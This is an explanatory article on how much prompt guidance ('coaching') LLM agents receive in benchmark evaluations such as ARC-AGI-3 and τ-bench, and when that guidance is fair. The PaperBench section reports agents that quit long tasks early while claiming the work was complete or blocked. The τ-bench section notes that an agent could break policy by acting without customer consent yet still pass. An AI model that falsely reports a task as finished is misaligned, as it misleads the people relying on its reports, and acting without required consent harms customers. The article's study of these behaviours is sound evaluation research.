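# Prompt coaching in evaluations of LLM agents: how much guidance models need, and when it is fair

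## What prompt coaching is

Prompt coaching is text in an AI system's instructions that goes beyond stating the task and the required answer format, and raises the system's performance on a test by telling the model how to behave or what to do. Examples include "Keep going until you have solved it", "the grey squares are walls", and, at the extreme, the answer itself. The same model can score quite differently under different instructions, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell how much the instructions contributed to it.

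### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. After training, the model's output depends on those weights, the text it is given (the prompt) and a little randomness.

By itself, a model answers once and stops. To have it play a game or repair software, a developer runs it in a loop in which the model picks an action, a program carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model picks again. A model in such a loop is called an agent. Everything around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. It includes the prompts, any tools such as a web browser, the memory that determines how much of the history the model sees, and the code that runs the loop. One of the prompts is the system prompt,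 the instructions that the model receives before the task and keeps throughout the run.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score reflects the whole system that ran the tasks, though people tend to quote it as the model's own. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap supports a claim about the models, but only under that harness. If each ran in an agent tuned separately for it, the gap compares two complete systems, and the better system may well contain the weaker model. The paper compares this to motor racing, where a fast lap reflects the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, not just the engine.

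Changing the system prompt can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same, so a score measures the model and its prompt together.

### A nearly empty prompt

ARC-AGI-3 is about as close to a prompt without coaching as a working benchmark can get. It is a set of 135 small video games, 25 of them public, described by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. The player isn't told what the coloured shapes are or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and teaches the basic mechanic through play, and later levels combine it with others. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players can rely only on very basic ideas,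 such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

Scoring depends on how many actions the player spends. For each level, ARC Prize divides the action count of a median human player by the agent's count and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. (A cap limits the credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more.) Exploration therefore lowers the score. Suppose the human needed 30 actions and the agent needs 60, half of them spent finding out what the keys do. A sentence telling the agent what the keys do would raise its score on that level from 25% to 100% without changing the model's skill at working out unfamiliar games.

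The April 2026 version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the five-sentence system prompt given to every model. It begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the other three sentences, the model is told that it must give the exact action it wants, that the harness will carry out the last action it names, and that its whole reply will still be visible on the next turn. At release, the best frontier model scored 0.5% under these conditions. That figure is badly out of date, and later results appear below.

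Even this prompt reveals that the game can be won, and its last sentence in effect tells the model that it has a notepad, though not what to write there. Some information of this sort is unavoidable. According to the instructions for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the harness accepts an action name or a small structured record with exactly one action in it, and a click needs two coordinates from 0 to 63. A model that lacked those facts would fail for reasons unrelated to how well it plays games. A prompt that states only the task and the action format is a baseline prompt, which is used as the comparison for a coached prompt.

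According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers got the same "system prompt" and list of available actions as the models, and nobody told them that the games had anything to do with AI. ARC Prize's developer documentation maps the first four actions to up, down, left and right, and a person at a keyboard presses arrow keys for them. If a model sees only the names ACTION1 to ACTION4, telling it the mapping would provide information that a human already gets from the keyboard. That seems better counted as action format than as coaching.

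### Other kinds of help

Coaching is easy to confuse with other things that raise a score, because the same harness often contains several of them at once.

A tool gives a model a new way to act. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in several harnesses, including one that let the model write and run its own code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to solve mazes, then added one for combat and one that modelled the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. Providing the interpreter is not coaching, but adding "start by writing a maze solver" to the prompt would be.

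Memory settings determine what the model can see of its own past, and they can change scores greatly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the older history summarised instead, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later found a similar gap with Astra on games that are not public. At the same reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features on.

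The changes the two organisations describe concern storage and include no advice on how to play. The organisations disagree about which setting makes the better test. Before attributing a higher score to a prompt, an evaluator has to rule out a storage change as the cause.

Worked examples in the prompt are closer to coaching. An instruction gives the model the lesson directly, while an example is a solved problem from which the model must infer the lesson. Zhu and colleagues group demonstrations with planning routines and retry rules as choices that the builder of a harness makes, and an example can help as much as an instruction. Keeping the two separate is still useful because a reader can tell what an instruction gave away, but it is much harder to tell what a model learned from three solved games. In some benchmarks, the examples are the task. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark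 of the ARC series, consists of a few input and output grids from which the test-taker must infer the rule.

Unlike further training, a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, can be read directly, and stops having an effect when someone deletes it. A benchmark's owner may still consider the two equally unfair. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper groups them together, objecting equally to training a model on imitation ARC-AGI-3 games and to filling a harness with "ARC-AGI-3 specific strategies".

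Guidance from training is much harder to see, as an example in the same paper shows. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid puzzles, where whole numbers stand for colours, its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor the colour code. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. A model given a bare prompt may therefore still have had guidance from its training.

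### A scale of guidance

Coaching comes in degrees. The scale below, which is this reference's own and not an established standard, orders prompt text by how much of the particular task its author has already worked out for the model. It does not rank text by how much it raises the score, since a plea for effort might help one model more than a page of facts helps another. The sample sentences are invented. Each is written as a single addition to the ARC-AGI-3 prompt, except that level 0 restates what an agent needs to act at all.

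| Guidance level | What the text supplies | Sample sentence for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Task and action format | "Reply with one action name, and for a click add x and y from 0 to 63." |
| 1 | Effort | "Keep going until you have solved every level." |
| 2 | General method | "Make a plan, explore before you commit to it, and verify each result against what you expected." |
| 3 | Domain facts and conventions | "The first level of each game teaches a mechanic that later levels build on." |
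| 4 | Strategy for this benchmark, or for a model's known failures | "On the first level, try each available action once and record which cells change." |
| 5 | A hint for a single task | "This game is a maze with guards, so work out where the patrols will be before you step." |
| 6 | The solution | "Play ACTION4, ACTION4, ACTION1, then click on (12, 40)." |

One way to recognise a level 1 or 2 sentence is that it still makes sense in the prompt of an unrelated benchmark, with little or no rewording. For example, "Keep going until you have solved every level" needs only one word changed to suit an agent that repairs software. A level 3 sentence makes sense only in its own domain. To write a level 4 sentence, someone must have studied the benchmark or read records of a model failing at it. To write a level 5 sentence, they must know what is inside one particular task.

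ARC Prize has built a version of Level 6, a "harness" that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. It released the harness to show that a score on the public set need not reflect any ability in the model, which is also why it refuses to put public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

When a prompt contains several pieces of guidance, it makes sense to assign it the level of its most specific sentence. For example, a prompt with twenty lines of encouragement and one line about patrols would be level 5.

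Some sentences are hard to classify. OpenAI notes that ARC Prize does not tell models playing ARC-AGI-3 how it will score them. Telling a model "You lose points for every extra action" would be level 3 because it states a fact, though a capable model could turn that fact into a strategy within a turn or two. Adding "so stop exploring once you know what the keys do" would make it level 4, because the prompt would then give the model the strategy.

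The wording of an instruction does not always determine its level, and sometimes one also has to know why the author added it. "Verify each result against what you expected" is level 2 when an author writes it as generally sound advice. It is level 4 if the author added it after reading fifty failed runs in which this model never checked anything. The model receives the same words either way, but in the second case a person has diagnosed the model's fault and put the diagnosis in the prompt.

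Whether a sentence in a prompt intrudes on an evaluation's construct (what the evaluation claims to measure) is a separate question from how specific the sentence is, so even low-level coaching can be harmful. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure exploration, modelling an unfamiliar world, setting goals, and planning. "Explore before you commit" is generic advice for an agent that books flights, but in ARC-AGI-3 it concerns one of the four abilities under test.

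One benchmark owner, ARC Prize, has an official testing policy that is meant to ensure no test-taker, human or machine, benefits from additional "information, context, strategy, or answers". Those words cover levels 3 to 6 well. It is much less clear whether the instruction "keep going until you have solved every level" counts as any of the four, since it contains no information about the games and little if any strategy.

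### When the rules are the task

The definition of coaching depends heavily on the words "beyond stating the task", which are easy to apply in ARC-AGI-3 because the task is so short, but harder to apply in customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that works for an online shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools to look up and change records in a database, and its system prompt contains the company's policy document. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent's replies contained any figures the customer needed.

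In one of the airline examples, a customer with a basic economy booking wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. Under the policy, basic economy bookings cannot be modified, and they cannot be cancelled more than 24 hours after booking. This booking is less than a day old, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

It would be odd to say that the airline's rules in that system prompt coach the agent, because they help determine which answers are right. Judged by its wording alone, the prompt contains a lot of level 3 guidance, since it is full of facts about the domain that help an agent do better. But without the rule "basic economy cannot be modified", the agent has no basis for refusing to change a flight. It may try to make the change, and the scoring program would mark the changed flight as wrong. Yao and colleagues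 wrote each customer's instructions so that exactly one outcome is possible under the policy.

This suggests testing a sentence by deleting it and asking whether a competent test-taker could still find out what a correct result would be. If they could, the sentence was coaching; otherwise it was part of the task. "Before you refuse a change, check whether cancelling and rebooking would get the customer the same trip" is coaching, because it adds no rule and a careful clerk could derive it from the two rules already there. It is advice on how to apply the policy, at level 4 if its author had τ-bench in mind. (Some developers have added advice to the prompt when they report τ-bench scores.) By the same test, the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game count as coaching and the rules of an airline do not, because a player can discover the game's rules by playing and is meant to do so.

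The deletion test does not settle every case cleanly. Some of τ-bench's restrictions are built into the tools, so an agent that tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. A strict reader could say that the agent would have found that rule by trial, so writing it down is coaching. The agent could not find the baggage allowance this way, because the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags and only the policy text gives the right number. The scoring program also cannot enforce some rules. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit consent has broken the policy but still passes if the database ends up correct. The deletion test has to be applied to the task as its designers define it, not just to what the scoring program checks.

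Every agent in τ-bench gets the same policy document, and following its long list of rules is a large part of what the benchmark measures. It is therefore reasonable to count the whole document as part of the task, and sorting it line by line on these grounds would be pedantic. Zhu and colleagues similarly assign the role and constraints in a customer-service benchmark to the benchmark, and planning routines and recovery instructions to the harness.

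However, whether an instruction is coaching doesn't depend only on who wrote it. If Yao and colleagues had ended their airline policy with "think carefully and do not give up", every model would have received the same encouragement, and the comparison between models would be just as even. But the sentence would still be coaching, and the scores would measure how the models perform with encouragement.

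## Drawing out an ability versus supplying it

Suppose an agent loses a game with the baseline prompt and wins it with a coached one. An optimist will say that the model could play the game all along and only needed better instructions, while a sceptic will say that the prompt's author solved the game and the model just followed the solution. Both can argue from reasonable premises, but each argument has a simple counterexample.

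### Two arguments

The optimist's argument starts from the model's weights:

1. Adding text to a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. A model's abilities reside in its weights.
3. Therefore the model had the same abilities before anyone added the text.
4. Therefore, when the model succeeds with the added text, the text has only revealed an ability that was already there.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and a model that replies "57". The reply is correct, but it is evidence only that the model can repeat a number on request, and the question was meant to test addition. The optimist is right that the prompt revealed an ability, since the weights have not changed, but wrong to assume that it was the ability being tested.

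Unchanged weights can't distinguish a fair hint from a giveaway, because a model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt contains. This problem remains even if nobody would put a whole solution in a prompt, since hints can have any strength between the bare question and the solution.

The sceptic's argument starts from the information in the prompt:

1. The coached prompt contains information that the task withholds.
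2. The model fails without this information and succeeds with it.
3. Therefore the success depends on the information.
4. Therefore the ability belongs to the author of the prompt, not to the model.

The sceptic's argument has trouble with a prompt that only states something every human tester already knows, such as what the direction keys do in ARC-AGI-3. A model that sees only the names ACTION1 to ACTION4 might spend so many moves working them out that it reaches the action limit. (According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize stops an agent on a level after five times the human number of actions.) If someone adds a sentence giving the four directions and the model then wins, every premise of the sceptic's argument holds. The sceptic therefore has to credit whoever wrote that sentence with finding the way through the maze, even though it supplied only four labels.

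Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a real case close to this, a dispute over whether language models can match a verb to its subject across several nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did this better than models. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models' success depended on those examples, but it would be strange to say that the examples supplied the grammatical ability.

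Winning even a small game takes several things, such as replying in a usable form, knowing what the keys do, finding out what counts as winning and planning a route, though both arguments treat success as the product of a single ability. A prompt can supply one of these things and leave the rest to the model. Whether that is fair depends on whether the test was meant to measure the one it supplied.

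### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced a version of this problem, since they can't ask their subjects what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains the distinction they rely on, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what the system does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows how to conjugate the verb.

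Infants drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall or that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a measure that doesn't depend on hand control. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one. The infants knew that unsupported objects fall, but their everyday behaviour had hidden this knowledge.

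Firestone contrasts this with a case in which the failure persisted after the obstacle was removed. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

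These cases suggest a rule, though Firestone does not state it in this form. Help is informative when a subject without the competence would fail even with that help. An infant with no expectations about gravity would have looked at both puppet scenes equally. Nim had years of sign language lessons and still did not learn the grammar. An answer key does not meet the rule, because anyone who can copy will pass.

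One of Firestone's remarks about image classifiers also applies to prompts. He discusses an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues on adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier mistake, say, a cat for a dog. The researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers. Images altered to fool these systems also fooled people, at least when they saw the pictures briefly. Firestone notes that this would have been less interesting if someone had programmed the human behaviour into the machine. The researchers had changed only what reached the classifier's input, so the rest of the behaviour was its own. Similarly, a model's success is more informative when the prompt changes only the test conditions than when it describes the successful behaviour.

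*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models using the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A child may fail the test because the question's wording confuses her. Similarly, a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it can solve the problem.

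### What can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that makes a competent system fail but isn't part of the competence being tested. They describe three kinds that affect language models.

Sometimes a test requires a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of finding out whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One was to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other was to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The models often looked better when their probabilities were compared. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from tracking grammar,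 and a model may be worse at answering them.

A model may also get too little computation. If it has to answer immediately, it can fail a problem that it solves when it may write out intermediate steps. The instruction "think step by step" helped for this reason. Muennighoff and colleagues found that allowing a model more "thinking" text improved its performance on hard mathematics and science questions, without any change to its weights or the questions.

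Finally, one process inside the network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do addition that wraps around after a certain number, as hours do on a clock. The network learned a general method, but the answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its test results until further training removed them.

On this account, much low-level coaching draws out an ability the model already has. "Think step by step", which is level 2 on the scale of guidance, relieves a shortage of computation without revealing anything about the problem. Examples that show the required format reduce the extra demand of getting the format right. It is less clear what a prompt could do about interference inside the network.

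It can be hard to decide which demands of a task are auxiliary, and researchers disagree. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which models did badly without a tool for running code. A prompt that helps with the counting is fair if counting has nothing to do with analogy, but it supplies part of the ability being tested if keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of what makes an analogy hard. More test scores won't settle this, because the disagreement is over what counts as analogical reasoning.

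Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary for a given system when the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. In principle, someone could check this by looking inside the model, but the criterion is hard to apply to a commercial model that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, uses the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Such factors can make a test too hard, as tiny print would in a history exam, or too easy, as when the correct option in a multiple-choice question is always the longest. The optimist assumes that coaching removes an irrelevant difficulty and the sceptic assumes that it adds an irrelevant aid, but either can be right about a particular sentence of coaching.

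Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that validity is a single inquiry into what scores mean and how people use them, rather than three separate types. On this view, a coached score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose an agent handles 80% of an airline's cases when its prompt includes a page of hints. That result supports the claim that the airline can use the agent with those hints, but not the claim that the model would have come up with them.

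### Ruling out the answer key

The phrase "ideal conditions" leaves a loophole, because the ideal conditions for passing a test might include having the answers. Harding and Sharadin try to close it. They identify a model with its core function, meaning its architecture and weights, and treat everything else as background conditions. The prompt is one of these conditions, much like the lighting in a room where someone is judging whether a vase is a forgery. They think that machine-learning researchers work, at least implicitly, with a definition along these lines:

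A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.

This handles the infant with poor motor control quite well, since a single set of good conditions is enough. Unfortunately it also lets in the answer key. So Harding and Sharadin add a condition:

A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at X.

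They sometimes call this aiming "trying", but don't claim that the model has intentions. An evaluator can test for it from the outside by editing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to X and stay the same if it does not.

When the prompt orders the model to output 57, a model that is obeying the order will still reply 57 if 23 is replaced with 24, whereas a model that is adding will reply 58. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60, to which the model happens to reply 57. This prompt fails for the opposite reason, because the reply will probably change if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus", even though the sum stays the same.

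Harding and Sharadin also separate two ways a prompt can help. They suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another, and that prompting the model to reason in steps raises its chance of success once it is attempting the task. They count both as changes in background conditions that leave the underlying ability unchanged. They would let evaluators write a different prompt for each model in a comparison, as long as no prompt supplies information that the model merely repeats.

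However, much coaching falls between a general nudge and a full answer. Suppose a model fails at addition unless the prompt explains the column method (line up the digits, start from the right and carry the tens). With the explanation, the model passes the test of changed inputs, since it now answers 58 for 24 + 34. It seems right to say that the model can add when it has these instructions. But if the benchmark was meant to measure whether a model can discover a method for itself, the run is no evidence of that, because the prompt supplied the method.

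So the verdict depends on stating X precisely. In ARC-AGI-3, X includes working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so the change that matters is a new game with different rules. A model that was relying on somebody else's strategy for the old game will apply it to the new one and probably lose. Harding and Sharadin admit that their behavioural test can't cover every case. For some very specific abilities, every change to the input matters, so there is no irrelevant change under which the output should stay the same. Behaviour alone also never fully determines which explanation of it is best.

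### Removing the help

A more mechanical approach is to remove the help and see how far the score falls. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses this to distinguish scaffolds that compensate, which extend an ability the system has, from scaffolds that contort, which produce a high score without the ability. He mostly has in mind long context windows, tools and systems that look up documents, but one could test a prompt the same way.

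Reynolds proposes testing a system with full scaffolds, with impaired ones and with none. In his invented example, one system's score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, and another's falls from 80% to 70% to 65%. He would say that the first system was relying on a contortion. As rough thresholds, he suggests that a scaffold is compensating if the score drops by less than 20 percentage points at each step, and contorting if it drops by more than 30 at the first step or collapses almost completely at the second. He also looks at whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives. The thresholds come from a single-author preprint, and Reynolds has not tested them on real systems.

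The fall in a model's score when text is removed from its prompt measures how much the model needed the text, not whether the text contained the ability under test. A model may go from winning to scoring nothing when it loses the sentence that explains the four direction keys. By Reynolds's thresholds that sentence was a contortion, although it told the model only what a human tester already knows. If a strong model already solves 85% of the tasks, an answer key raises its score to 100%. Removing the key lowers the score by just 15 points, so the key looks like mild compensation.

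Removing sentences is still useful because it shows where a gain comes from. If deleting one sentence from a forty-sentence prompt eliminates the whole gain, an evaluator can read that sentence and judge what it told the model. It's best to also test each sentence by adding it alone to the baseline prompt, because deletion can miss sentences that matter. When two sentences say nearly the same thing, deleting either one can change nothing, which leads the evaluator to conclude wrongly that neither matters.

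### Does the gain transfer?

A more informative test is to try the coached prompt on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that its author did not see while writing it. The tasks that the author did work with are the tuned tasks. For each group, the gain is the score with the coached prompt minus the score with the baseline prompt, and the transfer ratio compares the two gains:

transfer ratio = gain on held-out tasks / gain on tuned tasks

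This example uses invented numbers. One model attempts 50 tuned tasks and 50 held-out tasks with each of two prompts. One prompt contains tips about the tuned tasks, and the other contains general advice about checking results.

| Prompt | Tuned tasks | Gain | Held-out tasks | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips about the tuned tasks | 20% to 50% | 30 points | 18% to 24% | 6 points | 6 / 30 = 0.20 |
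| General advice on checking | 20% to 32% | 12 points | 18% to 28% | 10 points | 10 / 12 = 0.83 |

The tips look far better than the general advice on the tuned tasks, but the general advice helps more on tasks that the tips' author had never seen. Most of the gain from the tips was specific to the tuned tasks, as one would expect if their author had worked out those tasks for the model. A pure answer key would help only on the tuned tasks, so the ratio of its gain on unseen tasks to its gain on tuned tasks would be about zero.

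The ratio is unreliable when the gain on the tuned tasks is small. A gain of 6 points on 50 tasks is only three extra tasks, which a model's randomness could easily produce, so an evaluator should repeat the runs. Even with honest general advice, it is normal for the gain to shrink somewhat on other tasks, because authors keep the edits that seemed to work on the tuned tasks, and some of those edits helped only by chance.

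More importantly, a high transfer ratio does not show that the prompt drew out an ability. The instruction "On the first level, try each available action once and record which cells change" might help in every ARC-AGI-3 game, including games its author never saw, so its ratio could be close to 1. Yet it tells the model how to explore, which is one of the abilities under test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the term task-specific overfitting when a system's designers know the particular games, and domain-specific overfitting when they prepare it for games of that sort in general. Held-out games from the same benchmark can expose only the first. To detect the second, the evaluator has to try the prompt, with its wording adapted, on a quite different kind of task.

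### Who could have written the prompt?

Another approach is to ask where the information in a prompt came from. An evaluator can give the benchmark's public description to someone who has seen neither its tasks nor any record of a model failing at them, and have that person write a prompt. If the new prompt produces the same gain as the original, the gain did not depend on inside knowledge.

This helps with a sentence like "Verify each result against what you expected", whose level is unclear from its wording alone. If authors who have read no failed runs rarely think of it, its presence in the prompt probably reflects a diagnosis of the model's mistakes. But the test is easy to invalidate. If an evaluator collects fifty prompts from such authors and keeps the one that scores highest on the test tasks, the selection adds information about those tasks, even though none of the authors knew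 anything about them.

Another test is to have the model write the prompt. Suppose a model gets the baseline instructions, writes advice for itself before it has played, and then does much better with that advice in its prompt. No person supplied the advice, so the information in it must have come from the model. This would be strong evidence for the optimist. The gap in such a case is in propensity, what a model tends to do unprompted, rather than in ability. Similarly, many students know they should check their work in an exam but don't. Experiments with self-written "skills", instruction files that a model prepares for its own later use, are a practical version of this test.

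A failure here is harder to interpret. A model that has seen only the names of the four actions can't write down which one means left, however capable it is, because the meanings are arbitrary. So a model's failure to write a sentence shows that someone else supplied the information in it, but not whether that information was a harmless label or part of the solution.

The rule about help that would not rescue an incompetent subject suggests another control, giving the coached prompt to a much weaker model. If the weak model's score rises to match the strong one's, the prompt is probably supplying most of the ability. If the weak model stays near zero, the strong model must be contributing something of its own. But that could just be a better ability to follow long instructions, so this control is not proof either.

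### The harness that worked on one game and not on another

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an experiment that resembles a transfer test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not access at the time. The paper reports how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored with and without one of these, the Duke harness, on two games outside those three. On a variant of a game called TR87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a game called BP35, it scored 0.0% in both cases.

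To score 97.1%, the agent must have finished every level, using about as many actions overall as the human baseline. ARC Prize caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels the agent completes, so in a game with five levels, missing only the last one would hold the score to about 67%.

One of the paper's two conclusions is that neither perception nor the format of the interface is what holds frontier models back. For TR87 this is fairly convincing. Opus 4.6's near-perfect run through the same interface shows that its 0.0% wasn't due to an inability to make sense of a large grid of colours or to express its moves in the required form. This assumes that the model read the grid itself. If code in the harness had picked out the objects and given the model a list of them, the result would be much weaker evidence about the model's perception. A result from TR87 also can't rule out a problem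 of perception in BP35, where the score never changed.

The paper attributes the improvement to "the right handcrafted strategy" in the harness. That may well be true, but the experiment compares a whole harness with no harness, and OpenAI's experience with memory settings shows that changes other than advice can have a large effect. Measuring how much of the 97.1% came from coaching would require removing only the strategic instructions from the harness.

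The other conclusion is that harness performance on games the designers have seen "does not translate to unseen environments". BP35 fits this, but TR87 does not fit it well, because it wasn't one of the three targeted games either. If the researchers really had not seen TR87, their harness transferred to it almost completely. The paper's phrase "extreme bimodal performance" describes the results more accurately, since the help carried over fully to one game and not at all to another. The paper does not give the scores on the three targeted games alongside these figures, so we cannot calculate a transfer ratio. Averaging the two games would not make sense either, because the paper picked them to show the extremes.

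The harness may have helped even on BP35, where the score was 0.0%. An agent gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish, so one that had worked out most of the first level would score the same as one that pressed keys at random.

The Duke harness can't have contained the solution to TR87, because the researchers had never seen that game. But they knew three other games from the same benchmark, and they could have built in a way of exploring that suits games of this kind. Neither the transfer test nor the authorship test would detect this unless someone tried the harness outside ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize keeps this sort of handholding off its official leaderboard.

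The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could play an unfamiliar game at roughly human efficiency with help, but completed none of it without help. The 0.0% score is the relevant one for judging whether the model can work out a new game alone, while 97.1% is closer to what a skilled developer could get it to do, at least for that game. The answer also depends on the model, since GPT-6 Astra's later result with only its own notes suggests that a newer model can do for itself much of what Opus 4.6 needed outside help to do.

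## Instructions about effort and method

The harness that helped Opus 4.6 win TR87 contained a strategy, probably one suited to games of that kind. Much of the coaching in agents' system prompts is more general and consists of instructions to keep going, look around before acting, make a plan or check the work. These instructions are at levels 1 and 2 on the scale of guidance. They add no facts about the task, so they are the easiest kind of coaching to defend as elicitation, which means finding the conditions under which a model shows what it can do.

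### How general advice changes a run

An agent's run normally ends when the model sends a final message instead of another action, so the model decides when to stop. Developers write "keep going until you have solved it" to make it stop later. Telling a model to look around first changes which files or web pages it reads, and therefore what information it has for later choices. Telling it to plan makes it write more before it acts, which uses more computation on each step.

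A simple calculation shows why persistence can matter. Suppose each attempt at a repair has a 20% chance of working, the attempts are independent, and the agent can tell when one has worked. An agent that gives up after n attempts then succeeds with this probability:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That is 36% for two attempts and 67% for five. Persistence can turn an occasional success into a regular one, but it can't help with a task the model has no chance of completing.

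In practice, a model's attempts at a task are rarely independent, because a model that has misunderstood something tends to make the same mistake again. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, examined more than 1.5 million lines of agent logs and found over 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool although the error message listed the correct usage. Some agents acknowledged the mistake and then repeated it. Telling such an agent to keep trying would only give it more chances to fail in the same way.

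Extra effort also takes time and money, and some benchmarks mark it down. ARC-AGI-3 penalises unnecessary actions, so an instruction to explore thoroughly could lower the score of a model that had already worked out the game.

### Agents that stop too soon

In early 2025, some of the strongest models tended to stop working on long tasks too soon. *PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent a machine-learning paper and up to 12 hours to reproduce its results with code written from scratch. Another model then grades the work against a detailed list of requirements. When the researchers read some of the logs, they saw that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that the work was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

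The researchers therefore built a second harness, IterativeAgent, which removed the model's option to end the run early and used prompts that encouraged it to work in small pieces. The average score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and that of its smaller o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so it went from leading o1 by about 8 points to trailing it by about 8.

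These numbers do not measure the effect of the prompt alone, because the new harness forced the model to persist rather than just asking it to, and the advice about small pieces was added at the same time. The researchers suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had blocked early stopping in the original harness and left its prompt unchanged. That would mean the new prompt hurt Claude, but the paper reports no such test.

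Forcing o1 to keep working also had limited benefit. When the researchers let it run for 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only to 26.0%. On a subset of papers that human participants also attempted, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour. It wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it.

OpenAI tried to solve the stopping problem through prompting alone. Its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, for a model from April 2025, recommends three reminders in every agent's system prompt. The first tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", the second to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and the third, which is optional, to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

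OpenAI reports that these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, "by close to 20%". The guide doesn't give the starting score or specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. OpenAI's best result with GPT-4.1 was 55%. If that was the score with the reminders, the score without them was roughly 35% (for an increase in percentage points) or 46% (for a relative increase).

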